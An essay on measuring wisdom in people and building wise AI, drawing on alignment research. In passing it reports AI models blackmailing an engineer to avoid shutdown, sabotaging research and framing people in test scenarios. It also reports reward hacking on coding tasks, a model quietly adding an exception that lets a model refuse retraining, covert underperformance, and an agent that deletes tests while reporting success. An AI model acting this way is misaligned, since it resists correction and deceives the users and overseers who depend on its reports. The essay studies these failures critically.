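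A skilled con artist can do most of these things. He sees the situation as his victim sees it, finds out what he doesn't know and adapts his story. The moral foundation therefore has to distinguish wisdom from cleverness, but researchers have found that foundation hard to define. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues had to clarify for their critics what they meant by morality in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (2020). Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) cites empathy as an example of the field's inconsistent definitions, since it could be part of wisdom or separate from it.

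The simplest way to measure wisdom is a questionnaire that asks people how well they understand others, how often they look at events from several sides, and how compassionate they are. Grossmann notes that such questions invite flattering answers. Another flaw is that a person who is humble about her own judgement may rate it low.

Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin instead asked people to think aloud about a problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. People who replied that this would be utterly wrong scored low, while those who said it is usually a bad idea, but asked whether the girl was terminally ill or came from a culture with different customs, scored high. Trained raters gave marks for knowledge of life, attention to circumstances, tolerance of different values and recognition of uncertainty. A newer method asks people to recall a real conflict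 and report how they thought about it at the time.

The Berlin group found only a modest link with intelligence. Once they had taken personality and thinking style into account, intelligence scores explained only a few percent more of the differences in wisdom scores. This fits the claim that cleverness and wisdom can come apart in people, but a poor measure of wisdom would produce a weak link too. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

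observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between intelligence and wisdom were 0.6, and the intelligence test had a reliability of 0.9 and the wisdom test a reliability of 0.3, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.31.

Reliability here means that people who score high once also score high the next time. Trained raters usually agree fairly well about a given answer, but the same person can reason wisely on Monday and foolishly on Tuesday. *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* (2020) reports that people tend to reason more wisely about social challenges than about personal ones, although they know more about the personal ones. Testing people in many situations helps. If scores in any two situations have a correlation of r, the average over k situations has a reliability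 of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between situations is r = 0.3, a score from one situation has a reliability of 0.3, and a score averaged over ten has a reliability of about 0.81. Grossmann complains that researchers still rely too much on questionnaires that give no context. He also warns that many studies measure people once and then claim that wisdom leads to well-being, when well-being might as easily make people wiser.

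All these methods score how people reason but don't measure whether they chose well. Someone who read the raters' instructions could learn to mention culture and uncertainty in every answer without helping the girl decide. Wisdom scores are a proxy for wisdom, so Goodhart's law should apply to them as it does to exam results. This matters especially for language models, which were trained on a great deal of sensible advice and can imitate it fluently.

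### Metacognition for machines

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI. Its co-authors include Grossmann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. The paper describes wisdom as strategies for "intractable" problems, which analysis cannot solve.

The expected-utility formula shows what makes a problem intractable. It needs a number for how good each outcome is, which may be impossible to supply if the values involved share no common scale, or if the outcome would change what the person wants, as a religious conversion might. It also needs a list of outcomes with their probabilities, which is unavailable when the future is too uncertain or too unlike the past. Even with these inputs, the calculation may take more computing power than anyone has.

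People deal with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce possible answers. These include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as a risk score. The strategies often conflict, as do "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". People manage them with metacognitive strategies, which involve finding missing information, choosing between conflicting answers and checking that the result makes sense.

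One of their examples is Daphne, a leading cardiologist who realises she does not understand her patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether the patient is too unusual for his experience to apply, and finally adopts his view. She has used her stock of strategies to get from a puzzling case to an action she can explain.

Another example shows how this account could fail. Ron is a political consultant who imagines his candidate has lost and asks what might have caused it. This is good planning, but it would serve a would-be dictator just as well, and Ron never asks whether his candidate should win. Johnson and colleagues grant that wisdom includes more than metacognition. They point to evidence that people who reason wisely are more cooperative, and hope the same might be true of AI. But in people, shame, guilt and concern for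 reputation may connect wise reasoning to cooperation, and Johnson and colleagues note that a machine may not share our emotions.

Language models reportedly have some metacognition. They can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step helped. But they often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they are poor at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Most of these findings come from 2024 and 2025 and concern models that developers have since replaced.

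Training is difficult because developers usually reward a model's answers, and a model can earn that reward for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest teaching a model first to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, and then to carry out that strategy. Alternatively, developers could reward a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right. A model asked about a drug dose for an unusual patient would then get no credit for a lucky guess if it should have asked for the patient's weight. But Johnson and colleagues also cite research showing that models can invent accounts of their reasoning afterwards, so rewarding a stated strategy could teach a model to state the strategy without using it.

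If training is not enough, developers could change the system's design, for example by making it pause when its confidence falls below a set level or submit its reasoning to a separate auditor. Researchers could then test the system on new versions of the dilemmas psychologists give to people, since models may have read the originals. Experts could score the reasoning. Johnson and colleagues want the tests to include choices an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

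### Good advice and good conduct

Those choices matter because models can give better advice than they follow. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s column "The Ethicist". The ratings measure readers' opinions of the advice, not what GPT-4o would have done in the advice-seeker's place.

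Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied conduct more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that models sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In one scenario, the model has the goal of serving American interests and reasons that it cannot serve them after its shutdown, which is a simple example of instrumental convergence. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

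| Training text | Size, in millions of tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| An AI resists and reasons about its values | about 30 | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Good examples helped only a little on their own, but far more when they gave reasons. The advice did as well as the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It was also the least like the test, because in the advice a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

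Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, drafting each answer and then rewriting it using the relevant part of Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. So the model could already give thoughtful advice about other people's dilemmas while behaving badly in its own, much like the people who reason less wisely about their personal problems, and training on its own advice made it behave better.

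It is less certain that the reasons caused the result. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting, the rate was 19 percent, even though those answers also discussed what the person should do and why. The quality of the answers clearly mattered a great deal, and better answers may have differed in several ways besides having better reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why some of their methods work.

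They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model less harmful.

These results suggest that a model can learn to weigh an assigned goal against other things that matter, which is a large part of wisdom. But all three scenarios tested for harm, not for whether the model would notice that a goal was trivial or tell a Fitbit owner that she was missing too many dinners with friends to meet her daily target. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, released later, still cheated on many of Ghosh's coding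 tasks.

Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how models think, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen this too. Training Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

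One possible reason is that the model learns to play a character. In the podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey discusses how developers train models to do this and how models can slip out of character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas Aristotle's wise person would not behave worse under another name.

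*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents invented training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, somebody had already named these faults and built tests for them. A wise system would also have to cope with situations nobody had thought to test.

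Another difficulty with better tests of conduct is that capable models often recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, since one expects a model to behave better when it knows somebody is watching. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models even if the rates they measure are inaccurate.

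### A separate layer to question goals

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) proposes that a separate part of an AI system should question goals before the rest pursues them. He defines intelligence as optimising for a given goal and wisdom as deciding whether, and within what limits, to optimise for it at all. In one of his examples, a coding agent told to clean up a project deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success, leaving the project tidier but harder to repair.

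Chang's wisdom layer receives a proposed objective and first asks how far ahead it counts consequences, whose welfare it includes, and which losses nobody could undo. He writes the revised objective as

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

where U is the original objective, H the time horizon, R the range of people counted and I the irreversible losses. He gives no formula for T, but simple addition conveys the idea. Suppose a social media company scores an enraging video at 10 and a calm one at 6, counting only what keeps the viewer watching today. If the enraging video also does 3 points of harm to the viewer over the next year and 4 to people who never saw it, its revised score is 3, and the calm video wins.

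Next, the layer checks whether the action is admissible, for instance whether it involves deception or gives someone unaccountable power. This check considers more than harm, since a surgeon may cut a patient who has consented. If the checks conflict, the layer can revise the objective, take a reversible step in the meantime, ask a human or refuse. Humans can change the layer's rules through a separate channel.

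Chang does not let the layer combine everything into a single score. Suppose one plan scores 0.9 for its time horizon, 0.9 for the people it counts and 0.1 for avoiding irreversible loss, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The first plan has the higher average, about 0.63, but a rule that every score must reach at least 0.5 would reject it. Such a rule blocks the kind of trade behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, provided someone has listed the good that would be lost.

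A separate layer that judges a system's actions is attractive because it isn't rewarded for finishing the task and people can inspect it on its own. But it can judge an action only if it understands the consequences about as well as the system it supervises. If both are language models with similar training, they may overlook the same things. A system that learns from the layer's refusals might also find wordings that get past it.

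*Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI judge it tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. In one example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged an answer that encouraged a user to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Haiku found that the answer broke a rule on medical and similar advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation of any rule when that rule was part of OpenAI's much longer set. Asking the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, though further training and clearer rules did. A wisdom layer that had to check every consideration at once might miss violations that it would catch by checking each consideration separately.

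Chang acknowledges that his paper contains no experiments. His design is useful mainly as a list of questions that people should have to answer about an objective, and a company could put most of them to its own managers without building anything.

### Is wisdom just a longer list of goals?

Someone might object that instrumental rationality is enough for all of this. If a system had all of a person's ends, with the right weights, it would only have to find the best means to them. Many of the examples support this objection. Chang opens with a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back and so hides the damage until it is beyond repair. That patient presumably wants a healthy back and has chosen his means badly, like Banfield's man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats. Even Gilgamesh, the legendary king whom Chang praises for turning from the quest for immortality to the good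 of his city, did so after the quest had failed.

Chang replies that becoming better at pursuing a fixed objective does not give a system any authority to question that objective. He also appeals to the orthogonality thesis. Both points are sound for a paperclip machine, but the objector has already granted the system a full set of ends. Chang needs to explain why those ends would not be enough.

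A better reply is that somebody has to draw up the list, and doing so takes judgement. A hospital board that counts a grave case as 20 mild ones can write that ratio into a formula and then apply it without any wisdom. But the board needed wisdom to choose 20 over 10, and will need it again when a new treatment makes the old ratio look absurd. People also have to work out what vague ends mean in each case. On Grietzer's practice-based account, they don't pursue a list of final goals at all.

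A follower of Hume can still describe all this as desires adjusting to one another, and experiments are unlikely to prove him wrong. The disagreement matters less to an engineer than it seems, because the list would be incomplete on either view, and she would still need a system that notices gaps in its instructions.

### Whose wisdom?

People disagree about what is wise, so anyone who builds a wise machine has to choose whose ends to build into it. *AI's Moral Compass*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, criticizes Claude's constitution for containing its writers' liberal assumptions and recommends the Catechism of the Catholic Church as a firmer foundation. Johnson and colleagues raise the problem more generally. They ask whom we should align AI to, and worry that aligning it to today's values would make those values harder to improve.

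They propose giving AI the right strategies for reasoning instead of the right values. This helps less than they suggest. One strategy they mention is a bias towards inaction when an act risks harm by some group's standards, but a doctor who waits can also do harm, and preferring that harm to the harm of acting is a value judgement. Balancing viewpoints requires deciding whose viewpoints count, which is the same boundary of "we" that Simon thought reason could not settle. Chang's layer requires the same decision.

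A model will therefore end up with some values whatever its designers do. Schools also pass on values, and few people see that as a reason to do without teachers. But one company's model may advise hundreds of millions of people, so its mistakes would be much more uniform than those of schools, whose influence is local. Publishing the values at least lets outsiders dispute them. The critic in Eurasia Review, for example, could quote the constitution because Anthropic had published it.

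Disagreement also matters less for some banal outcomes than for others. Nguyen's relative and her friends did not need a shared theory of the good life to see that something had gone wrong with their holiday. An assistant could have asked the friends whether they meant to miss the opera, which would have appealed to ends they probably already had. It would need its own theory only to tell Wiener's engineer that he ought to prefer the music.

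### Would a wise machine obey?

A system that questions its goals may also question its instructions. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that allowed a model to refuse to carry out "with its own hands" a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same method taught it other unintuitive beliefs. This is one person's account, and the exception may not explain the failure, but a user who wants a docile model would be right to worry about an assistant that changes a request without saying so.

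Chang's design runs into this problem in his example of a whistleblower who discovers that her employer is defrauding the public. The rules forbid her to disclose the fraud, but the people who made them may be committing it. He concludes that a wise system must judge whether those in charge are legitimate, and that some of its rules should resist change by a corrupt institution. That resistance would be admirable if the machine's owner really was a fraudster, but a machine that wrongly judged its owner illegitimate could use the same rules to refuse correction. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists coaching whistleblowers, sabotaging code and assisting fraud among the misbehaviour found in models from several developers in the summer of 2026.

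A machine can question its goal without resisting the people who set it. After training on ethical advice, Kutasov and colleagues' model considered blackmail, rejected it, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company's leaders. Giving up its assigned goal made it easier to control. The paperclip machine would be hard to switch off because it never questions its goal, so in that respect a somewhat wiser machine should be safer.

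A system with doubts about a task can raise them, refuse openly or ask someone to decide, and in each case people still control the outcome. GPT-6 Astra instead underperformed without warning its users, who did not get the work they had asked for. However, if a model stops to ask about everything, its users will learn to approve its requests without reading them.

People may also come to trust a machine that seems wise too much. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi argues that most AI companies know that handing control to their systems would be deeply unpopular, but have no better plan for superintelligent systems. Johnson and colleagues expect AI to remain a tool for human decisions in the medium term, and ask whether people who rely on it would become less wise. If so, they would gradually get worse at judging its advice.
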